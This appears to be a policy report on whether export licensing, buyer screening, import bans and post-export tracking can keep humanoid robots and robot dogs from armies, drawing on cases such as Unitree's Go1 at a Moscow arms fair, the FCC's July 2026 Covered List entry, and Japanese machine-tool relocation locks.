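End-use controls depend on what the seller knows. Under the US rules, a seller "knows" something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true, and officials can infer that awareness if the seller deliberately ignored the facts. Suppose a dealer abroad orders thirty humanoids and asks for military radios and a bracket on each forearm. The manufacturer has to resolve the doubt, apply for a licence or refuse the order, rather than simply write "warehouse use" on the form and ship the robots.

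The US rule on military buyers covers national police, intelligence services and companies whose work supports military uses, as well as armed forces. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) reported in a letter that Unitree had supplied robots to Chinese police for surveillance. An American company that made the same sale to China's national police would be selling to a military user under this rule.

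The definition is broader than the licence requirement. For China, the rule has long covered only the kinds of goods listed in a supplement to the regulations, so an American robot maker would have to check whether its product is included. For Russia, it covers everything under US export jurisdiction. The Commerce Department can also tell a company directly that a particular customer or deal needs a licence, which is useful because the company can then no longer argue about what it knew.

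The EU's equivalent is narrower. Under its 2021 dual-use regulation, an exporter who knows that an unlisted item is intended for military end use in a country under an arms embargo must tell the national authority, which decides whether to require a licence. "Military end use" mainly means building the item into a weapon or other listed military equipment, or using it to make or maintain such equipment. A humanoid with a built-in machine gun would probably count, but an unmodified one that soldiers send to look around a building might not. The EU's separate sanctions on Russia are much stricter.

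China's general rule for unlisted items is based on national security, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. It does not clearly stop a firm from selling H2 humanoids to a friendly foreign army. The ban on selling unlisted drones for military purposes was clearer, but the government dropped it in November.

Some Chinese firms ignored the old ban. Investigators from Nordsint (2026) posed as a Russian customer, told Chinese manufacturers that they wanted drone components for military production or use, and found a network of companies willing to sell. These firms would have needed a reason to fear punishment, rather than better training in spotting red flags, because the customer had told them the purpose.

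### Who is on the lists?

A list of named buyers reduces this guesswork for sellers. Governments have also listed robot makers as suspected suppliers to foreign armies, and the legal effects vary widely.

| List | Example | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon list of Chinese military companies | Unitree, robot maker | The Pentagon may not sign or renew contracts with it |
| China's export control list | Jaia Robotics, US robot maker | Nobody may supply it with dual-use items from China |
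| US Entity List | Harbin Institute of Technology, a Unitree customer | Suppliers need a licence to send it US goods |

The Pentagon added Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026. The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) cites indirect state ownership and Unitree's status as a "Little Giant", a government label for specialised firms that brings tax breaks and cheaper finance. It does not mention any sale to the Chinese army. The ban on direct Pentagon contracts took effect on 30 June, and a ban on indirect ones follows a year later, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree* (2026).

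DLA Piper's *DoD updates and expands list of Chinese military companies operating in US* (2026) explains that the listing does not prohibit other trade with Unitree, although other agencies may use it in their own decisions. A US chipmaker can still supply Unitree unless another rule prevents it. The US House has also passed a measure that would stop the Pentagon from buying humanoids made by foreign adversaries, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. Both measures restrict what the Pentagon buys, so neither would stop a foreign army from getting a robot.

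China's list is an export control and has much stronger effects. On 22 June the commerce ministry added ten US firms, including Jaia Robotics and Teal Drones, in response to the Pentagon's additions. Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026) reports that Chinese exporters may not send these firms dual-use items and that nobody in another country may pass on such items from China. The ban probably covers only items on the control list, however. If so, Teal Drones could still buy a humanoid from China, but not a controlled robot dog.

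Officials can list only the companies they know about. A Georgetown University study found that 1,560 organisations won AI-related contracts from the Chinese army in 2023 and 2024, but only 338 won them repeatedly, according to Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Army to Rival the US*. A list of every past winner would be very long and would still miss new ones. The US Commerce Department's guidance therefore asks exporters to look for signs of diversion also among buyers that are not on any public list, as Kharon notes.

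### A robot dog with a rocket launcher

In August 2022 a Russian company exhibited a robot dog called the M-81, with an anti-tank rocket launcher on its back, at an arms fair in Moscow. A black cloth covered most of the robot, but its frame and sensors matched those of Unitree's Go1, a companion robot. The Moscow Times (2022) found the Go1 on Unitree's website for $2,700. A spokesperson for the Russian company attributed the M-81's shape to "bionics", the imitation of animals.

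Unitree said its products were for civilians and that it knew of no military use. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese robotic dog maker Unitree distances itself from Russian report*, the company blamed resellers and could not trace how the Go1 had been obtained.

The Russian company, Intellect Machines, had been registered only that April, at an apartment building in St Petersburg. Its director had previously run several firms that the tax service liquidated as inactive, according to The Insider. The reports do not identify the reseller, so the exact route is unknown. But a robot sold this way would pass through several points where someone could check the buyer.

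Unitree could have required its resellers to record each robot's serial number and buyer. This might not have prevented the sale, but it would have helped Unitree identify the seller.

The reseller had the best chance of stopping the purchase. A company a few months old, with a residential address and no obvious use for a robot dog, should raise questions, especially in a country at war. But checking the buyer would have worked only if Intellect Machines bought the robot in its own name. An employee could have ordered it as a private customer, and shops don't investigate everyone who spends $2,700.

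Chinese customs officers had little reason to stop the package. China's export control list had no entry for robot dogs in 2022, and a company that new was unlikely to be on any list of restricted buyers. Even under the rule that takes effect on 29 December, a small companion robot would probably fall below every threshold. Once the robot was in Russia, someone only had to attach a launcher that weighs up to 3 kg.

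Stopping this sale would have denied Russia very little, since the M-81 was a single exhibit at a trade fair, but the same route would work for a more important robot.

The robot dogs in Ukraine seem to have come through a more legitimate buyer. The Armourer's Bench's *Who Let the Dogs Out* identified them as Unitree Go2s from the Unitree name under one dog's camera, although several articles had called them British-built. If Brit Alliance bought them from a Chinese dealer, the dealer would have found a genuine security company in a country that was not at war. To learn about the Ukrainian brigade, the dealer would have had to ask who the company's own customers were.

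Rental could hide the user even better, because an exporter who checks a rental company learns nothing about its future customers. Litnarovych's *Russia Unveils "Domestic" Robot That's Actually Made in China* describes a humanoid that a Russian software firm showed at a business forum in 2025. The robot rents for $780 an hour. Nothing suggests a military purpose in that case.

### Promises not to arm robots

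In October 2022, two months after the Moscow fair, Unitree signed an open letter with Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics and three other robot makers. They promised "not to weaponize our robots or enable others to do so", and to review customers' intended uses "when possible".

Unitree's record of compliance looks poor. That December, North University of China, which does weapons research for the army, recorded a Unitree purchase as "weapon science and technology", according to Kharon. Unitree may never have seen the document, but a serious review of the customer would at least have led it to ask about the purchase. In July 2025, a college in Chongqing showed two armed Unitree dogs in a military training exercise, and one of them fired a rocket across an athletics field. US Marines also ignored the pledge when they fitted a rocket launcher to a Unitree robot and tested it in November 2023.

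Unitree has said that it does not sell to China's military, and in August 2025 it added that third parties had made all the military modifications. Sun thinks this is more or less true and that it shows the real problem: universities buy robots for research, some of those universities also work for the army, and the maker no longer knows how the robots are used. Kharon found at least eight university customers with licences for classified defence work. Refusing universities would be expensive for Unitree, because research and education brought in 73.6% of its humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025. Export controls would not normally affect these sales, since the robots never leave China.

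Outsiders also have trouble checking whether a Chinese company keeps its promise. New Chinese rules in March 2025 restricted what people may publish about the military. A RAND researcher told Kharon that Unitree could not legally disclose details of the army's use of its robots even if it knew them.

Sales terms give a maker more leverage than an open letter, because the maker can refuse service to a customer who breaks them. Boston Dynamics prohibits customers from arming its general-purpose robots, as Righetti and Boulanin note. Its robot dog Spot costs about $75,000, so the company can afford to look into each buyer. Unitree has sold robot dogs for less than $3,000, which leaves little money for checks. Sales terms also do not bind a second-hand buyer who never agreed to them.

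A pledge not to arm robots, even if kept, would still let armies use them for scouting and moving supplies. Some makers also want military customers. One of them, Foundation, supports defence uses as long as a person makes the final decision to use force, and it has not ruled out armed versions for the US military.

### How well can a buyer hide?

The case for controlling buyers is strong for a general-purpose machine. A warehouse humanoid and an army humanoid can be identical, so a technical threshold has to restrict both or neither. A buyer control lets the warehouse company buy its robots, and it does not become obsolete when new software gives the robot another skill.

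Targeting military buyers also works best against large orders, which matter most. Ukraine's 66,000 missions required a large fleet, with batteries, spare parts and people to repair it. An army that wanted a thousand humanoids would need the same support, and the manufacturer would probably notice repeated orders for replacement parts from one customer.

But an army can split its order among many dealers. Fifty dealers could each buy twenty robots and describe themselves as warehouse suppliers, and the seller is generally allowed to believe them if it sees no red flag. As more shops sell humanoids, each seller will know less about where they go. This already happens with robot dogs, and as the Go1 in Moscow shows, the maker may be able to find out little afterwards.

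Humanoids are still easier to control by screening buyers than robot dogs are. The parts for a humanoid typically cost at least $30,000, so many manufacturers can afford to check their customers and limit the number of dealers. A government could help by telling those manufacturers which dealers it suspects. Screening will get harder as prices fall, and armies will probably want more humanoids as that happens.

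## Can licensing work when rival countries sell the same robots?

If an American company turns away a suspicious buyer, the buyer can still get a humanoid unless other companies also refuse. Chinese companies made about 95% of the humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, and almost none of those machines will need a hardware licence under China's new rule. A buyer that Washington refuses can therefore try many other sellers, far more than it would have left if Beijing refused it.

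### Who makes the robots and who buys them

Makers shipped more than 16,000 humanoids from July to September 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of the year, according to Counterpoint figures in 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Omdia, another research firm, estimated shipments of roughly 13,000 for all of 2025, according to Ngo's *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (2026).

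The table gives three research firms' estimates for the first half of 2026. IDC's come from Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026), Counterpoint Research's from its own *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026), and Smart Analytics Global's from TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*.

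| First half of 2026 | IDC | Counterpoint | Smart Analytics Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| All humanoids shipped | Nearly 25,000 | Over 22,000 | About 19,100 |
| Shipped by AgiBot | Over 8,600 | About 9,700 | About 8,400 |
| Shipped by Unitree | About 5,000 | Over 7,000 | About 5,900 |
| Chinese makers' share | 95% | At least 86% | Over 97% |
| Chinese buyers' share | About 78% | Not given | Over 85% |

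The highest estimate for Unitree is 40% above the lowest. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026) notes that many of these figures come from the companies' own reports. The firms may also count different machines as humanoids. But all three sources show that China dominates the market. In the third quarter, AgiBot, Unitree and UBTech shipped about three-quarters of the world's humanoids, and the next two makers, Booster Robotics and Galbot, are also Chinese.

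Company targets are much higher than deliveries. UBTech delivered about 1,000 humanoids in the first half of the year, but has raised its 2026 target for its Walker S factory robots alone to 5,000. AgiBot had built 20,000 robots by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), but that figure is its total production since it began, not its sales. Industry-wide forecasts look more reliable. In August Counterpoint Research expected makers to ship more than 50,000 humanoids in 2026. Makers can reach that total by shipping 12,000 in the last quarter, fewer than they shipped in the third.

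IDC estimates that the average price of a humanoid fell from about $37,000 to just under $30,000 in a year. About 69% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibitions and government data centres. Counterpoint puts manufacturing at 13% of shipments and warehousing and logistics at 5%, so warehouse humanoids are still unusual.

Unitree listed its shares on Shanghai's STAR Market for technology companies in August 2026. Investors could apply for shares from 10 August, according to Global Times' *China takes 97% of H1 global humanoid robot shipments* (2026). The company was already profitable, earning 387 million yuan on revenue of 1.817 billion in the first nine months of the year, nearly four times its profit in the same months of 2025. A foreign competitor therefore can't expect Unitree to run out of money soon.

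The American makers are much smaller. Figure AI, Agility and Tesla each shipped between 150 and 500 humanoids in 2025, according to Omdia figures reported in Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025*. Tesla expects to deliver its first humanoids to outside customers at the end of 2027, according to a headline in 每经网's *前10月，深圳机器人出海同比增13.1倍* (2026). If IDC's figure of 95% for Chinese makers' share is right, all the makers outside China together shipped about 1,250 humanoids in the first half of 2026.

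### How many licences would governments have to issue?

The number of licence applications depends on how many robots companies export and how many each order contains. In the early 2020s BIS handled roughly 40,000 applications a year for goods of every kind. If three American makers each built 500 humanoids a year and exported half of them in orders of five, requiring a licence for every order would add 150 applications a year, an increase of less than half a percent.

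BIS would have more trouble answering quickly. On average, it processed applications more slowly in 2025 and early 2026, amid heavy staff turnover and a long government shutdown, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). BIS got $44 million more for 2026, for enforcement and protecting sensitive technologies, and has asked for another $215 million for 2027, which would more than double its enforcement team. More investigators could help catch front companies, but they would not speed up licensing decisions for honest exporters.

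China would have to handle far more licence applications if it removed the exclusion for two-legged robots. On 1 January 2026 it created a separate tariff category for "intelligent bionic robots", according to Shenzhen Daily's *New tariff categories added to boost high-tech trade* (2026), so customs officers can now count them. 钟 (2026), in *国产机器人，前8个月海外卖了350亿，广东独占鳌头*, reports that China exported 14,458 of them from January to August, worth 1.168 billion yuan, or about 81,000 yuan ($12,000) each.

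eWeek's *China's Surgical Robot Exports Surge 3.3-Fold as High-Tech Trade Grows* notes that this category covers robot dogs as well as humanoids. Some headlines count the whole category as humanoids, including Hüseynzadə's (2026) *China exported more than 10,000 humanoid robots in the first half*. IDC's shares suggest a much lower number. If Chinese makers shipped 95% of the world's humanoids and Chinese buyers took 78%, the makers sold about 17% of the world total abroad, or about 4,250 humanoids in six months, assuming that Chinese buyers bought almost nothing foreign. More than half of the "humanoids" in the headline were probably robot dogs or other machines.

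The next table converts these figures into numbers of applications, again assuming five robots per order. The last row uses IDC's forecast of 750,000 shipments in 2030 and assumes that Chinese makers still sell 17% of the world total abroad.

| Exporters | Humanoids exported per year | Licence applications per year |
|---|---|---|
| Three US makers, in the example above | 750 | 150 |
| Chinese makers, at the pace of early 2026 | 8,500 | 1,700 |
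| Chinese makers in 2030 | 127,500 | 25,500 |

The Chinese totals could be too low. CNMRA, an industry website, estimated that about 30% of Chinese humanoids went abroad in 2025, while IDC's figures imply about 18% for early 2026. Using the higher share would raise the totals in the Chinese rows by about two-thirds.

Licensing humanoids would therefore be manageable today, even for China. By 2030 it could require more than half as many applications as BIS used to receive for all products combined. The number of applications depends as much on order size as on total sales. If the average order were fifty robots, the 2030 total would drop to 2,550. But falling prices attract customers who buy only one or two robots, and officials would have to spend time reviewing those orders even though they pose little military risk. A government could exempt small orders, but an army could then avoid licensing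 by splitting a large order into small ones.

### If Washington refuses

Suppose a logistics company in Kazakhstan orders twenty Digit warehouse humanoids from the American company Agility, and BIS suspects they will go on to the Russian army. Exporting Digit to Kazakhstan probably doesn't require a licence, but BIS can tell Agility that this sale does, and then deny the licence. The buyer would then start looking for a substitute.

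The table compares some of the options, using approximate prices and loads from the makers. Unitree is the only one of China's five largest humanoid makers that sells to British buyers at published prices, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. The others would probably quote for an order of this size.

| Robot | Public price | Moving warehouse bins | Scouting a building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit (refused) | None | Its main job, up to 16 kg | Possible, with new software |
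| Unitree G1 | $16,000 at launch | Too small for most bins | Suitable for short trips |
| Unitree H2 | $30,000 | Light bins, after training | Suitable |
| UBTech Walker S2 | None | Up to 15 kg | Possible, with new software |
| AgiBot G2, on wheels | None | Suitable on flat floors | Cannot climb stairs |

If the Kazakh company really runs a warehouse, the refusal sets it back, because Agility has designed Digit around one job and a Chinese replacement might need months of adjustment before it worked as well with the company's shelves and software. But Chinese robots are catching up. Counterpoint Research reports that AgiBot has groups of G2s working on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts, and that UBTech sells mainly to carmakers and electronics factories.

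If the company is a front for the Russian army, the refusal barely hinders it, because twenty H2s could do the scouting instead. They would cost about $600,000 at the published price, which might well be less than the Digits, and only the vaguer national-security provisions in Chinese law could require a licence for the sale. The refusal would therefore do more harm to a genuine warehouse company than to the army.

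The United States can sometimes extend its controls to goods made abroad. In June 2026 the German engineering company Bosch agreed to pay about $36 million over sensors and car software it had made in Germany and supplied to the Chinese company Huawei. Miller & Chevalier explain that the sale needed US licences because the plants relied on equipment that was a direct product of American technology. In theory the United States could write a similar rule for humanoids that depend on American chips or designs.

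Such a rule would be harder to enforce against Unitree than against Bosch. Bosch has a large American business to protect and reported its own violations. Unitree already faces restrictions in the United States, and its basic G1 works without American parts. The rule would have more effect on makers that rely on NVIDIA's onboard computers, but it would also give them a new reason to switch to Chinese ones.

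Refusing a licence could deny a buyer much more if American humanoids could do something important that Chinese ones could not. At the start of 2026 the two countries seemed to be specialising. According to the research institute MERICS, more than half the exhibitors in the humanoid section of a major trade fair that January were Chinese, while NVIDIA presented new models and simulators for robots. If that pattern continues, America's advantage will be in software and computers, so a licence for the complete robot would control the part of the product where the United States is weakest.

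### If Beijing refuses

China's licensing rule covers robot dogs, so a refusal in early 2027 would most likely involve a machine like Unitree's B2. A power company that couldn't get one could buy Boston Dynamics' robot dog, Spot, for about $75,000. Spot walks at less than 6 km/h and carries 14 kg, while the B2 can run at more than 20 km/h and carry about 40 kg. Spot would be adequate for inspecting a substation. An army that wanted to carry ammunition over rough ground would lose more by switching to Spot, though it could use a tracked vehicle instead.

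For humanoids, the effect of refusing a license depends on the size of the order. Suppose China removed the two-legged exclusion and refused an H2 order from a third country. A buyer that wanted twenty robots could probably get similar ones from the United States or Europe by paying more and waiting longer. A buyer that wanted a thousand would need most of what all makers outside China combined shipped in six months, and those makers have other customers. Tesla could eventually fill such an order, but not before the end of 2027 if it keeps to its schedule.

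By firmly refusing to license exports, China could therefore deny a large buyer something valuable for at least a year or two, and it would need little help from allies. The United States can't currently do the same. The difference comes entirely from market share and would shrink if companies elsewhere expanded. China also has a reason not to refuse, because its humanoid makers want foreign sales.

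### Why a common rule is unlikely

The usual answer to foreign availability is for all the main suppliers to adopt the same control. The Wassenaar Arrangement would be a poor forum for agreeing on a humanoid control. Russia could veto a new entry on the control list, and would have an obvious reason to do so while fighting in Ukraine. Even if Russia agreed, the entry would not bind AgiBot or Unitree, because China is not a member.

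Since 2024, smaller groups of countries have avoided the Russian veto by adopting similar controls nationally. France and Britain introduced controls on quantum computers and some advanced chip technology early that year, and Canada did the same in the summer. In September 2024 the United States published similar controls, with a licence exception for countries that had adopted equivalent ones. The EU added many of the disputed items to its common list in 2025. No treaty connects these measures, and each government changes its own law, but the American exception gives other countries a reason to adopt equivalent controls.

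Coordinated licensing works reasonably well for chip-making equipment because the United States, Japan and the Netherlands make most of the best machines. The same countries could apply it to humanoids within months if they could agree on a definition. But even if every country except China joined, the group would control only about 5% of current shipments. It could have more effect by licensing scarce parts, such as Japanese gearboxes.

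An agreement between the United States and China would cover nearly the whole market, but it would leave out the buyers that worry the two governments most. The United States is mainly concerned about the Chinese army, which can buy Chinese robots without any export, and China's export licences could not stop American companies from selling robots to the Pentagon. The two governments might still agree to refuse sales to terrorist groups and a few armies that neither wants to strengthen. Russia would be the hardest case, because China has not firmly cut off Russia's supply of drone parts or machine tools.

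### Washington restricts imports instead

The United States chose to control robot imports. On 28 July 2026 the communications regulator, the FCC, added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that it considers an unacceptable security risk. Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone can import, market or sell them in the United States, and equipment on the list can't get it.

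The security judgement came from a group of agencies convened by the White House rather than from the FCC. The group sent the FCC a written determination on 27 July, and the law then required the FCC to act, according to an FCC public notice (2026). The agencies reasoned that dependence on foreign robots could disrupt the American economy and national security if supplies stopped. They also reasoned that, because the robots are connected to networks, someone could use them to spy on Americans or take control of them remotely.

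As evidence of the second danger, the determination cites an actual case in which someone gained remote access to thousands of foreign-made robots in American homes, reportedly as many as 7,000, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). The case is good evidence that home robots can have bad security, but weaker evidence for a ban based on where a robot was made, because American companies can also write insecure software.

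Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) gives the details of the definition. A device is covered if it:

- moves on the ground and operates at a distance from a human operator;
- weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any dock;
- has a sensor and a data connection of at least 200 kilobits per second;
- runs software that controls it, which can include a learned model on board or on a server.

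This definition covers almost every humanoid and robot dog, as well as delivery robots, warehouse vehicles and the larger robot vacuum cleaners. It excludes cars, trains, drones, underwater vehicles, medical devices and fixed factory robots. It is much easier to apply than the export lists because it does not distinguish military robots from civilian ones.

The rule can treat even a robot assembled in the United States as "foreign-produced." A robot counts as American only if it is made in the United States and domestic parts make up more than 65% of its total parts cost. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. If a company in Ohio assembles a humanoid from $60,000 worth of parts, including $30,000 of imported actuators, the robot is foreign-produced because only half of its parts by cost are domestic. For the robot to count as American, the company would have to reduce the foreign share of that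 $60,000 to less than $21,000, and to less than $15,000 from 2029.

Because actuators are usually the most expensive parts of a humanoid, a company that imports all of them will normally fail the test even if everything else is American. Parts from Japan or Germany count against the maker just as Chinese ones do. The rule can keep a robot built with imported actuators off the American market, but it does not stop anyone from importing the actuators separately.

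A maker that fails the test can ask the Pentagon for a conditional approval. The maker has to disclose its ownership and suppliers and present a plan to move production to the United States, including how many people it will hire and how much factory space and investment it will add. The Pentagon's decision is final, and applications close on 1 January 2028.

The ban applies only to new models. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), shops may keep importing and selling models that already have authorisation, owners may keep using their robots, and the rule does not affect purchases by the federal government. Sidley describes a waiver that also lets makers send out software updates to protect users of older models, at least until January 2029, but does not cover hardware changes. A Chinese company can therefore keep selling a robot body that was approved in 2025, but that body will become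 harder to sell each year as better ones appear elsewhere.

The exemption for government purchases is an odd gap in a security measure. The GUARD Act, which would bar the Pentagon from buying humanoids from foreign adversaries, would close part of it. The House of Representatives passed the Act on 22 July 2026 as section 163 of the annual defence bill, which had not reached final passage as of August, according to the law firm blog Cleary Trade Watch. The Act exempts robots permanently installed in controlled factories, as well as some medical devices. It may have little practical effect, because other rules already limit what the Pentagon can buy.

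### What each kind of control can reach

An import ban suits the United States better than an export control in one important respect, because it does not depend on other countries. If the United States refuses to sell a humanoid to Kazakhstan, China can fill the order, but no other country can overrule an American decision to keep a new Chinese humanoid out of American power stations. The FCC can also check a model once instead of examining every buyer.

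The ban can also create a market for American makers. *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the measure, calls the ban primarily a security action but also welcomes it as industrial policy. It argues that Washington acted before foreign robots became as established in American homes and factories as foreign equipment had become in telephone networks. The point about timing is fair, since replacing equipment that an industry already depends on costs far more than keeping it out.

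But an American import ban doesn't stop armies in third countries from buying Chinese humanoids such as the H2, and it may even encourage these sales. CNMRA estimates that North America took about 30% of China's humanoid exports in 2025. If Chinese makers can't sell their new models in the United States, they have more reason to look for customers in the Middle East and South-East Asia, and perhaps to vet them less carefully.

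An export control could, in principle, deny those customers a robot, and it would give officials a record of who had asked for one. It could not protect American households from robots that spy on them. An export control also reduces domestic companies' sales abroad, whereas an import ban protects those companies from competition at home.

### Control early or sell first?

The argument for licensing humanoids early is that a government can't recall a robot once it has been exported. A robot exported in 2027 may still be working in 2032, with better software than its maker imagined, and armies may want humanoids much more by then. Early licensing would also take little administrative work. At 150 applications a year, BIS could learn which buyers are a concern and which questions to ask before the volume became unmanageable. If it waited for proof that humanoids matter in war, armies would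 already have stockpiled them by the time it wrote the rules.

Opponents of licensing can point to the American controls on commercial drones, most of which BIS gave up in 2026. American humanoid makers are in an even weaker position. They start with a few percent of the market, pay more for parts if they avoid Chinese suppliers, and need foreign orders to bring those costs down. Each robot at work can also produce recordings for training better models, so a lost sale may give a rival data as well as money.

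The import ban weakens this objection but does not remove it. American makers will face less competition at home, so they may survive the loss of some foreign customers. But in Kazakhstan, Kenya or Brazil, they will still compete with robots that cost less than $30,000 and need no hardware licence. Even a six-week wait for a licence could lose them the order.

On present figures, the opponents of a general American licence requirement for ordinary humanoids are right. It would deny buyers very little and would hurt companies that have hardly begun to export. The case for early control is stronger when a government knows something bad about a particular buyer, because refusing one customer does little harm even if that customer then buys from a Chinese company. It is also stronger for any future American robot that is clearly ahead of its rivals, for as long as the lead lasts.

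China faces a different choice because it has 95% of the market. It could require licences for humanoids without immediately losing many orders to foreign makers, and buyers it refused would have few other places to buy. Over time, though, buyers who had waited nine weeks for a licence might begin to support other suppliers. A lighter option would be to extend the registration procedure in China's drone rules to humanoids. That would give Beijing a record of where the robots were going and require little more than paperwork from honest exporters.

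## Can a robot be tracked after it is exported?

A registration system would record where exporters said their humanoids were going, but not where the robots ended up. People use "tracking" to mean four different ways of finding that out. The table shows how each would apply to the warehouse company's order of twenty humanoids.

| Method | What it shows | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Customs records | What the exporter declared and the first destination | The declaration is false, or the robots cross another border unrecorded |
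| Inspecting the buyer | Which robots are on the site that day | The robots leave after the visit, or the host government keeps inspectors out |
| Location reporting | Where the reporting device is while it has a connection | The owner disconnects it or separates it from the robot |
| Remote locking | Nothing by itself, but it can stop the robot | The command never arrives, or somebody removes the lock |

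### What records and visits miss

IStories' *How Russia Imports Machinery for Arms Production and Can It Be Stopped* (2024) used customs records to trace the machine tools that Russia bought in 2023, and found several errors in the records. They listed Autologistika as the importer of almost a billion roubles' worth of Korean machines, but an employee told a journalist posing as a customer that the company only provided transport. The records also included a machine from a Spanish dealer, who had papers showing a sale to Istanbul. The dealer suspected that the Turkish buyer had named the Spanish company on a false declaration.

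The description of the goods can be false too. Moiseienko's *How Banned Japanese CNC Machine Tools Secretly Flow Into Russia's War Machine* describes a Russian supplier's offer of two lathes with Japanese controllers to a nuclear engineering firm. The supplier reserved the right to change the equipment's name in the contract.

Customs records are more useful for tracing a robot back to its first buyer. If the exporter declares serial numbers and somebody later finds one of the robots in a barracks, investigators can identify that buyer and begin their inquiries there. Unitree could not trace the robot dog at the Moscow arms fair this way. China's new requirement to declare goods that fall just short of control thresholds will add performance figures to the records, but not the names of later owners.

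An inspection can catch a false declaration, but its findings go out of date quickly because humanoids are easy to move. Twenty of them can leave in a lorry the same evening, whereas a 220-tonne propeller mill will still be there next month. Inspectors also need the host country's permission, so American officials depend on the Chinese government's cooperation to visit a buyer in China.

### Machine tools that lock when moved

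Japanese machine-tool makers have tried to track exported machines with relocation detectors. Citizen fitted them to some exported machines from 2001, according to American Machinist's *Machine Tools as WMDs*, and Mazak had begun putting them on every new machine by December 2007.

A 2010 notice from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry sets the requirements that a machine's relocation detector must meet for the exporter to get easier terms. The maker must guarantee that the machine will stop working if anyone takes it off the floor where it was installed, even to another floor of the same building. Only the maker holds the unlocking code, and it must get the exporter's consent before releasing the code. The exporter promises to check whether the buyer has broken its pledges about the machine's use.

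DMG MORI's *Export Control* describes a stricter version that uses satellite positioning. Before an installation, authorised staff register the site's coordinates and the name of the employee who will go there. The employee takes a second reading on site, and the machine can start only if the two match. This combines a location check with an inspection, and it doesn't need a permanent internet connection. A thief can't bypass the check by disconnecting the machine, because it still needs a code to start.

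Japan has used the locks to make licensing easier. Under the 2010 notice, the owner of a locked machine can move it within the country without the exporter's prior consent, provided nobody else gets the right to own or use it. Since May 2025, exporters have been able to send locked tools to some countries under a bulk licence, according to the ministry's 2025 summary.

In 2014 the ministry also made the lock a condition of "stock sales" to many countries. In a stock sale, a dealer buys a controlled machine before finding a customer for it. The change made such sales to China and India possible. This is the most useful part of the precedent for humanoids, because a dealer who keeps a dozen in stock cannot name the end users on a licence application either.

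Toolmakers disliked having to fit the lock on machines for countries where they could previously sell without it. In a 2015 letter, CISTEC, a Japanese body that advises companies on export controls, asked the ministry to exempt seven Asian destinations, including Thailand and Taiwan. It said the lock made small lathes too expensive to compete, and that firms without local service staff had to send someone from Japan to enter the code. It also objected that the requirement penalized honest dealers because others kept breaking their pledges.

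Locks that disable a machine when it is moved also burden honest owners. Techdirt's *Latest Twist On DRM Of Physical Products* describes the owner of a Mori Seiki mill who found that it would shut down if he moved it and stay off until the maker supplied a code. The Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association's *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024) tells owners to consult the supplier before moving a machine, even to escape a natural disaster.

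The locks do work at least some of the time, since CISTEC and the toolmakers' association would otherwise have had little reason to propose a procedure for cases where they activate. In 2021 the two groups asked the ministry not to treat an unauthorised move as a breach of the buyer's pledge if the lock had activated. Under their proposal, the exporter would send photographs of the whole machine, its serial number and the lock's status.

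But many Japanese machines have reached Russia in working order. *Japan says Russian military obtained banned machine tools via Chinese firms* (Prots, 2025) reports that more than 300 Tsugami machines went missing after being sold to seven Chinese companies, and that investigators had traced about 30 to Russia. Nobody could disable them remotely, so Japan ordered Tsugami to stop supporting them. Machines made abroad are another gap, because a condition on a Japanese export licence does not automatically apply to a machine built in China. When investigators for StateWatch's *"Lost" Machines* (2025) posed as Russian buyers, a Chinese dealer offered them lathes from Tsugami's Chinese subsidiary.

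DMG MORI, which now puts detectors on all its machines, admitted in August 2024 that third parties might have delivered some of its products to Russia illegally. Successes are harder to see than failures because there seems to be no public count of the diversions that locks have prevented.

A humanoid would trigger a relocation detector within its first few steps. Its lock would instead need to let it move inside a permitted area and stop it outside, as drone makers have done with geofencing.

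### Drones that identify their pilots

DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, introduced geofencing voluntarily in 2013. Its drones compared their satellite position with a map of restricted areas and would not fly into them. An update let users with verified accounts unlock some of those areas themselves, since a surveyor, for example, may have a good reason to fly near an airport (Fortune, 2015).

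DJI later removed most of these barriers. From 13 January 2025, its apps showed American no-fly zones as "enhanced warning zones", following similar changes in Europe the year before (DJI, 2025). Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones in restricted areas* reports that pilots get a warning but can fly on. DJI argued that the operator should bear the responsibility and that the authorities now had the Remote ID signal. Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* quotes the company comparing this signal to a licence plate. Because the geofence was voluntary, DJI could remove it with a software update. A government that wanted to rely on a geofence for humanoids would have to make it a condition of the export licence.

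DJI drones broadcast an identification signal that put their operators in danger in Ukraine. DJI sold a receiver called AeroScope, meant for police and airports, that used the signal to locate nearby DJI drones and their pilots. Russian forces used the receiver to aim artillery at Ukrainian operators. *How Ukraine learned to cloak its drones from Russian surveillance* (C4ISRNET, 2022) cites an instructor who told Radio Liberty that casualties were high at first because operators took too few precautions. In May 2022, Ukrainian operators found software that switched the signal off using a command already in the drone's firmware.

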